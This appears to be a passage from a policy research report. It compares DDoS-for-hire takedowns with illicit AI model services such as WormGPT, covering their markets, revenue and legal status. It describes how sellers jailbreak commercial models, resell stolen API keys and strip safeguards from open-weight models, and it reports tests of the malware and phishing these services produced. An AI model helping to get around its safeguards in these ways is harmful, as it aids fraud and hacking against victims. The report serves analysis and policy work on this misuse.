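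Similarweb's estimates may also be too low after a seizure. Two weeks after the operation, Similarweb estimated that the seized addresses received about 2,500 visits a day, but the researchers' own logs recorded about 15,000 sessions, some from bots. If Similarweb also missed many visits to the new addresses, the returning booters kept more of their audience than the published figure indicates.

The booters' own attack counters support this. Light Blue Touchpaper lists the booters that reported more than 1,000 attacks a day on 26 December 2022, twelve days after the seizures. Ten of them were seized booters under new names. Together they reported about 45,000 attacks a day, down around 43% from at least 78,000 before the seizures, although one of the ten had doubled its attacks.

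That comparison overstates how well the returning booters did because it leaves out the least successful ones. The second most active booter before the seizures, with 10,809 attacks a day, is missing from the later list. The counters can also be false. Even so, the 43% fall in attacks is much smaller than the 75–90% fall in visits, and there are good reasons to expect a difference. A heavy customer who reads the booter's Telegram channel will find the new address, whereas someone who only browses probably won't. Resellers send their orders by API, so they may never visit the website.

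### Why attacks recovered when visits did not

The fall in visits therefore overstates how much business the seized booters lost. But the December counters still show a large loss, and traffic did not recover later. After the second wave, the sites that reopened attracted hardly any visitors, so other providers must have supplied many of the attacks that brought the total back up.

Vu and colleagues attribute most of the recovery to new booters. The booters' weekly counters show that it came from small services, none of which won a significant share of the market. This explanation is the best supported because it is based on counts for individual booters, and it is plausible because a booter is cheap to set up. Some of the new services may have belonged to operators who had abandoned a seized name, but the counters can't show this.

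The largest booters probably contributed less. According to Vu and colleagues, the two major booters that survived both waves grew only in line with their earlier trends.

At least one of the two booters that "survived" may have lost a domain and reopened. Light Blue Touchpaper's list from two days before the seizures shows that the FBI took down 17 of the 20 most active booters, including the largest. The largest working booter it spared reported 2,616 attacks a day, against 23,166 for the market leader. The list may also omit the two survivors because their counts were implausible. The counts on the list add up to about 600,000 attacks a week, while the total in the later study is 55 million.

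A change in attack method can explain only part of the recovery, because the honeypot counts, which exclude botnet attacks, recovered too.

Some or all of the fall in attacks in December 2022 may have been an ordinary Christmas lull. If so, attacks could have returned to normal with fewer customers finding a substitute service.

No published study has followed individual customers from one booter to the next, which would show directly where they went. Police could try this with the customer databases they have seized, by checking how many email addresses from a closed booter later appear at another.

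### One large survivor in 2019, many small ones in 2023

The December 2018 seizures left the market more concentrated. The FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Smaller booters also gained customers, but fewer. Some new booters opened right after the seizures and closed within weeks. Others appeared after about a month but added little to the total. The number of attacks began to grow again only in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

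Collier and colleagues thought this concentration would make the market more vulnerable, because police could do a lot of damage by removing the one dominant booter. By December 2022 police had probably lost that opportunity, since the most active booter on Light Blue Touchpaper's list had about a quarter of the attacks reported by the top 20.

The outcomes probably differed because of which booters police left running. In 2018 one large booter stayed open, with a known name and working servers, while its main rivals were gone for months. In 2022 the FBI hit nearly all the large booters at once, and those that returned did so within days, so there was no untouched market leader to take over the others' customers. The smaller operation of May 2023 partly fits this explanation, since one major booter took over some of the seized booters' business, though without the growth seen after 2018.

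A market of many small booters is harder for police to disrupt with a few seizures. It may also serve customers worse, because small booters break down more often and scams are harder to spot.

### From reflection attacks to botnets

Collier and colleagues infer a move to botnets in 2019 from their research in booter communities and from the booters' own attack counters, which rose while honeypot counts stayed flat. The botnets often flood victims with web page requests that look normal.

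It is less clear that police caused the change. Companies such as Cloudflare have become good at filtering reflected traffic, which gives booter operators a commercial reason to offer other kinds of attack. Since 2021, network operators have also worked to stop customers from forging return addresses, which reflection attacks require. Booters had changed methods before without police pressure. Most of the growth in attacks in 2017 and 2018 came from LDAP, which booters adopted because it amplifies traffic so well.

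The December 2022 data don't show whether seizures push customers towards direct attacks. In Netscout's alerts, UDP attacks fell by about 16%, or 16,000 a week. If TCP attacks had replaced all of those, the TCP count would have risen by about 5%. The estimated change in TCP attacks was −1%, with a margin of error from −8% to +6%, so even a complete switch could have gone undetected.

The longer trend toward botnets is easier to see, since by April 2026 the U.S. Justice Department was targeting botnet services. A botnet doesn't need a hosting company that tolerates forged addresses, but its operator has to keep control of thousands of hacked devices. Police can attack that control directly, as they did with four large botnets in March 2026.

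### From one forum to many channels

HackForums banned booters in October 2016. A few months later someone opened a replacement forum, Stresserforums, which attracted almost 800 members and over 7,000 posts before it closed in April 2018, around the time police seized Webstresser. Several later forums used the same name, but none became popular.

Instead, each booter now runs its own channel, usually on Telegram. Discord often bans such channels quickly, and the Discord channels that Vu and colleagues monitored had far fewer subscribers. Telegram bans sellers too, though they may return. StealthMole's *Dark Storm Team* (2026), a security company's investigation of a hacking group that also sells DDoS attacks, reports that Telegram banned the group's owner around 1 May 2025 and that he was back by the next day with a different account.

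The scattered channels are less useful to newcomers than HackForums was, because newcomers have to know a booter's name before they can find its channel. They work well for existing customers, because an operator who loses a domain can send the new address to every subscriber within hours. The forum ban may therefore have reduced the number of new customers while making later website seizures easier for operators to survive.

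### Reprisals

Some attackers responded to police action by choosing different targets. Attacks on the Netherlands rose 146% after the Webstresser seizure. This was probably a reprisal, since attacks fell or did not change significantly in the six other countries that Collier and colleagues examined.

Honeypots had been recording about 1,500 attacks a week on Dutch targets, so the rise amounts to a modest 9,000 or so extra attacks in total. Attacks worldwide fell by about 50,000 over the same period, even with the Dutch increase included. A few thousand attacks on schools or public services can still do real damage in a small country.

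A single reprisal can also be very large. In September 2016, soon after Brian Krebs published the leaked vDOS data, the Mirai botnet hit his website with what was then reportedly the largest DDoS attack on record.

Takedowns don't usually seem to provoke reprisals. After the FBI-led seizures of December 2018, attacks fell in both the United States and the Netherlands. Vu and colleagues published no estimates by country for the 2022 operation, in which American, British and Dutch police took part, so a rise in attacks in one of those countries could have gone unreported.

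## What do illicit model services sell, and what do they depend on?

Most illicit model services that researchers have examined sell access to a model that someone else built. The seller adds a brand name, a chat page and a way around the model's safeguards. Some sellers take the money and supply nothing. The paid market looks small. WormGPT 4, one of the best-documented services of 2025, had 571 subscribers on Telegram, whereas the booter Webstresser had more than 138,000 registered users.

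Model services also leave more work to the customer than booters, which carry out the attack themselves. A model service supplies only text or code, so the customer still has to find victims and send the emails or run the program. This extra work probably explains some of the difference in demand.

### Four types of service

The simplest type of service resells access to a lawful AI company's model. The seller opens an account with the company, collects customers' requests through a website or chat bot, and forwards them through the company's API. The seller usually adds a jailbreak, which is text that manipulates the model into ignoring its safeguards. The seller needs no AI hardware but depends on the AI company, which receives every request and can close the account.

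Sellers often hide this dependence. One example is Xanthorox, a service with a public website and open contact details on Discord and Telegram. Its creator says it runs custom-built models on its own servers, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, but Google reports that it relies on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software.

Resellers sell access to ordinary models through other people's accounts. They offer log-ins, prepaid credit or API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, found an active trade in chatbot accounts on hacking forums, where many users quickly hit their usage limits and want cheap premium access. Some of the supply comes from API keys that owners left exposed online. TechAfrica News (2026), summarising a Google report,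 describes a black market that relies on these keys.

Resale gets around the provider's account rules, such as bans and regional restrictions, but usually leaves the model's own refusals in place. Much of the trade therefore falls outside the definition of an illicit model service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, presumably to save money or to get around regional blocks. Its audit of three of these resellers found signs that some supplied a different model from the one they advertised.

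Other sellers host an open-weight model, and either remove its safeguards themselves or download a version with the safeguards already removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original versions of this kind published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. About 41% of the entries are small enough to run easily on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. These sellers don't need an AI company's permission and can keep using a downloaded copy if the original disappears, but they have to own or rent the computers that run it, and more capable models generally need more expensive computers.

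*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 52 websites that ran on open models without safeguards. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of them, while only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Many therefore have no obvious connection with cybercrime. About 35% sold credits, 37% sold subscriptions and the rest were free. Most (71%) also offered ordinary models with safeguards, some from companies such as OpenAI, so one business can belong to several types.

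A fraudulent service has little or no product behind it. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, paid three services, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared, but none did. The researchers were able to buy seven other services, so about three in ten of their purchases got them nothing. Cheated customers are unlikely to complain to the police, which helps fraudulent sellers.

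The table summarises what each type needs:

| | Thin layer | Resold access | Hosted open-weight model | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | An AI company's API | A steady supply of other people's accounts or keys | A downloaded model | None |
| Hosting | A small web server, chat bot or app platform | Little; a relay server if customers connect by API | A computer with a suitable processor, owned or rented | A sales page |
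| Payment | Usually cryptocurrency | Any method that is hard to trace or reverse | Cryptocurrency, or cards if a payment company accepts the business | Cryptocurrency, because buyers can't reverse the payment |
| Advertising | Forums, marketplaces and Telegram | Forums | Forums, Telegram and directories of AI tools | A well-known name and press coverage |
| Customer channel | Chat page, Telegram or Discord | Private messages or an API | Chat page, API or Telegram bot | Telegram or email, until the buyer pays |

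The types differ mainly in the first row. Each can replace a web server or a sales channel fairly easily, but a thin-layer service stops working when it loses its model supplier. A reseller also needs new stock whenever a provider closes accounts. Both businesses can use stolen keys, which let a thin-layer seller pass the cost of running the model on to the victim.

### What researchers found in 2023

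*Malla*, short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first systematic study of these services. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, from November 2022 to October 2023. They found 25 listings for 14 paid services, on five of the nine sites. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

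The study's better-known total of 212 samples includes 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a bot built on an existing model. The researchers included a bot if it gave a usable malicious answer in at least one of three attempts. These bots are good evidence that jailbreaks were easy to find in 2023, but the study's evidence about commercial services comes from only 14 products.

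The advertised prices of the 14 varied widely. DarkGPT charged $0.78 for 50 messages, while BLACKHATGPT cost $199 a month. Two products, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were simply jailbreaks that sold for ten of HackForums' own tokens each. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the services and gave each the same 31 malicious requests three times. The last column shows how often a request for malicious code produced a program that compiled and that no antivirus scanner flagged:

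| Service | Price | Model behind it | Code that compiled and went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 63% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 52% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak only | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Modified Llama 2, an open-weight model | 21% |
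| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak only | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Evil-GPT cost $10 and did much better than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. The three services built on GPT-3.5 ranged from 5% to 67%, so the choice of jailbreak apparently mattered a good deal. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used no jailbreak because OpenAI's older Davinci models rarely refused a request.

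Six of the seven services whose model the researchers identified therefore depended on OpenAI. The study obscures this by labelling the Davinci models "uncensored", a term it also uses for open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI hosted the Davinci models itself, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when it retired them in January 2024. Nearly all the free bots depended on two companies, with 180 of the 198 running on OpenAI's models and 16 on Anthropic's.

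The services also relied on ordinary internet companies. BadGPT's website used Cloudflare, as booters' websites often do. XXXGPT had a demonstration on Poe from at least July 2023 to March 2024, although the demonstration broke Poe's rules. Three sellers took payment through Sellix or BTCPay Server, which let online shops accept cryptocurrency.

Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of open-source software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled but none worked. Many just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. Seven of the services' exploits worked against a deliberately insecure training system, which suggests that the models could reproduce textbook attacks but not adapt them to a real target.

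The phishing material was also mediocre. The researchers showed genuine and fraudulent emails to 83 people in the United States, who recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails and 69% of phishing emails that predated these models. For websites the figures were 73% and 58%. The test left out senders' addresses and web addresses, which often reveal a fraud. All these results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better code and prose than GPT-3.5 did.

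### What WormGPT earned

WormGPT made this market famous in summer 2023. Its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, at first sold it only on HackForums, which had banned booters in 2016. He told Krebs on Security (2023) that WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and that roughly 200 customers had paid for it. He said it differed from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT only in the large collection of data behind it.

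Lin and colleagues list a price of €109 a month. Krebs on Security reports licences costing €500 to €5,000, presumably for longer or broader access.

The usual figure for WormGPT's revenue, $28,325 in just under two months, is almost certainly too high. Lin and colleagues got it by adding up 84 payments to one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They report receipts of 0.2414 bitcoin worth $26,783 and 2.41 ether worth $1,542, which imply prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether. But that summer, bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 and ether at $1,500 to $1,900.

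At those market prices, the two addresses received about $10,000 to $12,000. The published dollar amounts are close to the price of one bitcoin and one ether in autumn 2023, so the researchers may have entered the price of a single coin instead of the value of the payments. The lower total also fits the €109 that customers were paying, then worth about $120, because it averages $115 to $140 per payment. The published total averages $337.

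The corrected figure is roughly $6,000 a month, about three times what the booter Asylum Stresser averaged but only a sixth of what vDOS took in before PayPal cut it off. WormGPT may have earned more through other addresses. The 84 payments can't account for 200 customers, so either many customers paid another way or the creator exaggerated the number.

Even the corrected figure measures how many people were willing to pay, not how many used the product. Some buyers, including the researchers, received nothing. The security company SlashNext tested WormGPT in July 2023 and got it to write a phishing email, so the product did exist. But its sales page was still online in June 2024, long after its creator had announced its closure.

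### WormGPT's successors

Other sellers have kept using the name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes WormGPT 4, whose sales campaign began around 27 September 2025. It cost $50 a month, less than half the original's monthly price, or $175 a year or $220 for permanent access. The sellers advertised on Telegram and underground forums and wouldn't disclose which model they used.

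The permanent plan is a little suspicious because it costs less than five monthly payments. A seller who pays an AI company for every request would lose money on a heavy user within months. The offer makes more sense if the seller uses stolen keys, hosts a small model, expects customers to lose interest, or doesn't plan to stay in business long.

WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, who may not all have been customers. At the three booters with usable records, between 1.4% and 23% of registered users paid. If those rates applied to the Telegram channel, WormGPT 4 would have had between 8 and 130 customers, paying at most about $6,500 a month in total. This estimate is rough because people can buy through the website without joining the channel, and many subscribers may be journalists, researchers or police.

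KawaiiGPT, a free competitor that Unit 42 first identified in July 2025, had a similar following. It reported just over 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week, and its Telegram channel had 180 members. Its creator claims to have built a custom model, but one of the creator's updates mentions Grok and Claude, so KawaiiGPT may also depend on commercial models.

In Unit 42's tests, WormGPT 4 wrote a threatening ransom note and a working script that encrypts files. Unit 42 did not test whether a novice could break into a computer and use them, so the results don't establish its conclusion that such products let novices carry out attacks that once required expertise. The company also sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger.

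Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, says the underground market for AI tools "matured in 2025" and that several products now combine phishing, malware and the search for software flaws. Google has better access to evidence than most security companies because it can observe misuse of its own models. Still, a wide choice of products doesn't show that many people buy them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* gives more examples of advertised tools from 2026, but Sophos did not check whether the tools worked, and several were open source.

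Free software built on models without safeguards has grown much faster than the known paid services. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Most seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the applications, and it labelled 411 of them, about 25%, as explicitly malicious. No human checked the labels, so that share is approximate.

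### Stolen and resold access

Resale may well be a larger business than branded criminal chatbots, but it is harder to measure. No published study appears to give reliable prices or sales figures for stolen AI accounts. Hughes and colleagues could identify the resale of OpenAI credit as a separate topic on hacking forums within months of ChatGPT's release, but none of the AI topics they tracked exceeded 100 new threads a month. Their method left many threads unsorted, so the true counts are probably higher.

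Interest in resold access has recently shifted towards Claude, Anthropic's model, which forum members began using widely for programming in January 2026. Hughes and colleagues also found a notable increase in scams that year, generally by sellers who offered Claude accounts or upgrades and didn't supply them. Fraud is attractive here because buyers already know and want Claude, and the fraudster doesn't need a model.

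### Do criminals use these products?

The best evidence on demand comes from the same study, which was co-written by two of the researchers who studied booters. The team collected 97,895 threads that matched AI-related keywords on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added data up to July 2026.

They found a lot of curiosity about criminal chatbots but very little evidence that anyone benefited from them. Members mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the products couldn't produce working code without expert help. At any one time, WormGPT appeared in fewer than 25 threads. Discussion of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024. The apparent developers of one such product, which like WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, wrote that a jailbroken ChatGPT would give equal or better results.

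Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak demand. Most programming in cybercrime is generic, such as building a website or processing a list of addresses, so an ordinary chatbot will do it without a jailbreak. Beginners who want to attack someone can already buy or download a ready-made script, which is easier than getting a model to write one and then fixing the mistakes. The researchers found no market for AI tools for running booters either, although booter operators have plenty of tedious work to automate.

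A separate count from the dark web fits this account. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments, up to January 2026, in nine fraud and hacking communities on the forum Dread. The names of general-purpose models and related terms appeared 968 times, and the names of WormGPT and four similar products appeared 109 times, a ratio of about nine to one, or seven to one without the generic term "LLM".

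The Dread figures measure conversation, not use, and the search covered only five criminal brands, so it would have missed Xanthorox. But AI of any kind came up in just 0.3% of posts and comments. Of the 1,102 that mentioned AI, 682 were in the hacking community and a total of eight were in the communities devoted to banks and money laundering.

Research on open forums may miss some of the ways private groups and skilled criminals use AI, because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful technique would have produced a visible trade in guides, tools and services, as earlier ones did. This is a good argument about subscription services, which have to advertise to keep attracting new customers, but it is less convincing for a small group that builds a tool for its own use.

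This may be why the forum researchers and Google reach such different conclusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, based partly on investigations of break-ins and on activity on Gemini, Google's own model. The attackers covered by those sources include well-resourced groups, some working for governments, that can use AI heavily without buying anything from WormGPT 4. Both accounts could therefore be right.

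Stronger safeguards could still increase demand for paid services. Forum members have complained since late 2024 that jailbreaks for the main chatbots are hard to find and often stop working within days. A seller who kept a jailbreak working could save customers much of this trouble. But so far forum members have mostly shared jailbreaks among themselves or turned to older open-weight models, and Hughes and colleagues found no revival of interest in criminal chatbots.

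Image services are a partial exception, because they sell a finished product. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 forum advertisement for fake nude pictures of real people at $1 each, or 90 for $75. The customer needed no skill, much like a booter's customer. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, since people have little reason to pay for something an ordinary model will produce for free.

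## Is selling access to a model without safeguards illegal?

Selling access to an AI model without safeguards is usually legal in the United States, Britain and the EU. It becomes a crime if the seller uses stolen accounts or knowingly helps customers commit crimes. In Britain and the EU, it is also a crime to supply a tool meant for hacking. Image generators are the main exception. Britain and the EU now ban tools for making fake sexual pictures of real people, even when nobody can prove how a customer used them.

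The answer matters because most of the action against booters depended on booters being illegal. American investigators had to show a judge probable cause of a crime before they could seize a domain. The FBI agent who phoned the owner of HackForums could credibly threaten legal action. If Britain's search adverts worked, they did so by truthfully telling people that DDoS attacks are illegal. PayPal didn't need booters to be illegal, since a company can close accounts that break its own rules.

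### The law against booters

American prosecutors mainly use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against DDoS-for-hire services. The Act makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally by sending it data without authorisation, and damage includes making the computer unavailable. It also covers attempts and conspiracies, and another statute punishes anyone who aids a federal crime as if they had committed it. In December 2022 prosecutors charged the alleged operator of IPStresser with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. They say the service had more than two million registered users and launched 30 million attacks, KrebsOnSecurity reports.

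In Britain, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Section 3A bans supplying an "article" for computer misuse, with a maximum of two years. The supplier must intend someone to use it for an offence or believe that someone is likely to. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to have similar offences.

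Most booters tell customers to attack only their own equipment. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), no court properly tested whether running a booter breaks American law until September 2021, when a jury convicted Matthew Gatrel. His two services had helped about 2,000 paying customers attack more than 20,000 targets. The US Justice Department says the three counts were impairing computers without authorisation, conspiring to do so and conspiring to commit wire fraud. Gatrel received two years in prison.

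The verdict shows that calling a booter a "stresser" doesn't guarantee an acquittal, but juries don't give reasons and their verdicts don't bind other courts. In Britain the operator of Titaniumstresser pleaded guilty, so his case didn't settle the question either.

A disclaimer is best understood as evidence of the operator's intent, and prosecutors can rebut it with stronger evidence. In an affidavit for the May 2025 seizures, quoted by the U.S. Justice Department, investigators called the claim that the services were for testing a pretense. They cited thousands of messages that they said showed both operators and customers understood that the targets belonged to other people. The affidavit was written to support a warrant and is not a court's finding. But even when customers own the target, a reflection attack uses strangers' machines without permission, which is hard to reconcile with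 honest testing.

### Stolen access

Sellers of stolen API keys are in the weakest legal position. American law bans trafficking in stolen access credentials with intent to defraud, and using someone else's key without permission is probably unauthorised access under British law. The EU's 2013 directive covers the sale of passwords and access codes for breaking into computer systems. None of these laws depends on whether the model has safeguards, so prosecutors don't have to argue about why customers wanted access.

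A seller who opens an account honestly, pays the bill and adds a jailbreak is much harder to prosecute. The seller has almost certainly broken the AI company's terms of use, so the company can close the account or sue, but breaking a contract is not normally a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, ruling that people don't "exceed authorized access" merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the seller had opened the account with a false identity or a stolen card.

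### Helping a customer commit a crime

A booter operator takes part directly in each attack, because the operator's own server sends the traffic. A model service produces text or code that the customer must then use to commit the crime, so the seller is usually an accomplice at most.

Proving that a seller is liable for customers' crimes takes more evidence. To prove aiding and abetting, an American prosecutor must show that someone committed the crime and that the seller meant to help. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, but the crime need not be completed. Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further by covering people who assist an offence believing that someone will commit it, even if nobody does.

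The seller's advertising and messages are therefore important evidence. Someone who promotes a chatbot for phishing and helps a customer fix malware has supplied much of the evidence against himself. Someone who advertises an "uncensored assistant" and never reads the conversations is probably legally safe, even if some customers are criminals. Requests to a chatbot can be harder to interpret than orders to a booter, which include the address of a target. A request for a program that scans networks could come from a criminal, a student or a company's own security team.

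### Tools made for computer misuse

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to people who supply an "article" that they believe is likely to assist hacking. The Act's definition of "article" includes programs and data but doesn't mention services. A seller who sends customers a model to download supplies an article. It is less clear whether a seller does so when the model only answers questions through a website, although malicious code in the answers could count. For phishing, prosecutors could also use the Fraud Act 2006, which bans supplying articles for use in fraud and carries up to ten years in prison.

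The EU directive is narrower in a different way, because it covers only programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access. A model trained on malware and sold to hackers might qualify. An ordinary model whose publisher has removed its refusals probably doesn't, because it also answers many other kinds of questions. The United States has no general federal ban on supplying hacking tools, so prosecutors there usually need to prove that the supplier took part in a crime.

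### Sexual images of real people and children

Lawmakers have gone much further with image generators. The table shows how four bans stood in early December 2026:

| | Britain: images of adults | Britain: images of children | EU | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct banned | Making, adapting or supplying a generator | The same, plus possession | Selling, putting into service or using a generator | Letting people use a generator, or advertising one |
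| Main protection for suppliers | They took all reasonable steps to prevent images made without consent | They did not know or suspect what the tool was | Adequate safeguards, unless such images are the intended purpose | The tool requires substantial human skill |
| Maximum penalty | 3 years in prison | 5 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
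| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not yet in force | Applies since 2 December 2026 | On hold since 2 October 2026 |

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers programs, electronic information and services, which avoids the doubt over section 3A. A supplier commits the offence if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for making fake intimate images. A seller therefore gains little by calling a "nudify" app a photo editor. Directors and managers are also liable if they consent to or connive at their company's offence.

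Customers in Britain can also commit a crime, because a separate law makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of another person without their consent or to ask someone else to make one. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Use and Access Act including new intimate image related offences* dates the change in the law to 6 February 2026. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government acted after a controversy over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Police could now warn customers of these services as bluntly as they warn customers of booters.

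The offence for child-abuse image generators is stricter, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that it will apply throughout the United Kingdom. It will matter most when police find the tool but no images, because making and distributing the images is already illegal. A seller who produces them for customers can therefore be prosecuted even before the new offence takes effect.

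The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) comes closest to banning the sale of a model simply because it lacks safeguards. It amends the AI Act to ban two kinds of system. The first is intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child-abuse material. The second lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and produces such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. A general image service can therefore break the law even if its owner never intended it to make such material.

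The EU ban is regulatory, so an infringement normally leads to a fine. The AI Act's duties on users don't apply to people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so action against most private customers depends on national criminal law. The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on interpreting the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

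American federal law still focuses on the images themselves. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to share real or fake intimate images of people without their consent, but victims can't use it to sue for damages. Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that a bill to let victims sue had passed the Senate twice by April 2026 without reaching the House floor. Older federal laws ban sexual images of identifiable children, including those made by altering innocent photographs.

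Texas and California have laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Minnesota bans access to the technology and lets people depicted in the images sue for up to three times their actual damages, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) describes the law's exception for software that requires "technological or artistic skill" from its user. The ban thus covers services that do the work for an unskilled customer, as a booter does, but not conventional photo editors.

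Minnesota's ban was in effect for only two months. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, argues that the ban violates the constitutional right to free speech, a question the courts have not yet settled. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court suspended the ban while the case continues. A lower court had refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

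### What remains legal

These laws leave a large gap for text models. A model that never refuses can help a novelist write a convincing murderer or a security team test its own network. Most of the websites that Lin and colleagues found running open models without safeguards offered no help with hacking, so hacking laws may not apply to their owners.

Publishing such a model is often legal too. Thousands of uncensored versions are openly available on Hugging Face. The AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, but Commission guidelines from July 2025 treated someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than about a third of the original's training compute. Removing refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

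The websites that host these models have further protection. Under both British image-generator offences, a company storing a user's file is not liable if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A police notice could therefore get a nudify model taken down without a prosecution. A notice about a general-purpose text model would have much less force, because storing one is not normally an offence.

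### Should there be a new offence?

A new offence of supplying a model service without safeguards would let police act before they could link the seller to a customer's crime. They could seize a website because of what it offered and tell customers that the service was illegal. At present, an advert saying that uncensored chatbots are against the law would be false. Hosting and payment companies would also have a clearer reason to refuse these businesses.

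The main difficulty is defining the crime. Ordinary chatbots differ in what they refuse, and some models are published without being trained to refuse anything. A law against selling access to any model that lacks a safeguard would therefore cover many harmless services. If the offence instead depended on how well the safeguards worked, a company could become criminally liable because someone found a new jailbreak.

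During the debate on the EU image ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse or jailbreaks. The final ban partly follows this approach, requiring only reasonable safeguards, but these must account for foreseeable workarounds. Even this compromise would be hard to copy for generated text, because a realistic nude picture of a real person is fairly easy to recognise, whereas the same code can be used for a security test at one company and a break-in at another.

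Security researchers have good reason to worry about a broad ban. In 2007 Germany criminalised making or supplying programs whose purpose is to commit computer crimes. The country's constitutional court said in 2009 that the law did not cover ordinary dual-use tools, but by then uncertainty had led some developers to withdraw their security tools or stop work on them. Researchers who study how safeguards fail may need to remove them, and others may need to publish the resulting model so that colleagues can check the work.

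The image laws only partly solve this problem. Britain's Act has defences for the security services, for the communications regulator Ofcom and for people preventing or investigating crime. It has no separate defence for academics or independent testers, who would have to argue that their work prevents crime. The EU regulation allows people to test whether a system can produce child-abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence.

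Hughes and colleagues found weak demand for criminal chatbots, which also makes a broad offence harder to justify. Even with such an offence, customers could still download a model and run it themselves. Enforcement would fall most heavily on visible businesses and researchers who use their real names, because anonymous sellers are harder to find. In the United States, a broad ban would also face a free-speech challenge, like the one against Minnesota's law.

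A narrower offence is easier to defend. Britain could state that section 3A covers services as well as programs, and the United States could ban knowingly supplying a service for computer crime, with an explicit defence for authorised testing and research. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the seller knew or intended, but they could use advertisements and customer messages as evidence, as they do with booters. Such a law would cover WormGPT and its imitators, but not a seller who offered the same model without mentioning crime. Many sellers would probably rewrite their advertisements to avoid it.

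## What has happened when such AI services came under pressure?

Pressure on AI services has shut down individual sellers and made one large website remove its models of real people. No published study shows that this pressure has reduced overall use. The only useful measurements concern sexual images. The evidence on criminal chatbots and stolen access consists of company announcements and what sellers and customers wrote at the time.

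### WormGPT closed, but its name came back

On 8 August 2023, Krebs on Security identified WormGPT's creator by following an old HackForums nickname to his TikTok and Instagram accounts. He answered questions willingly and said he wasn't running the service for money.

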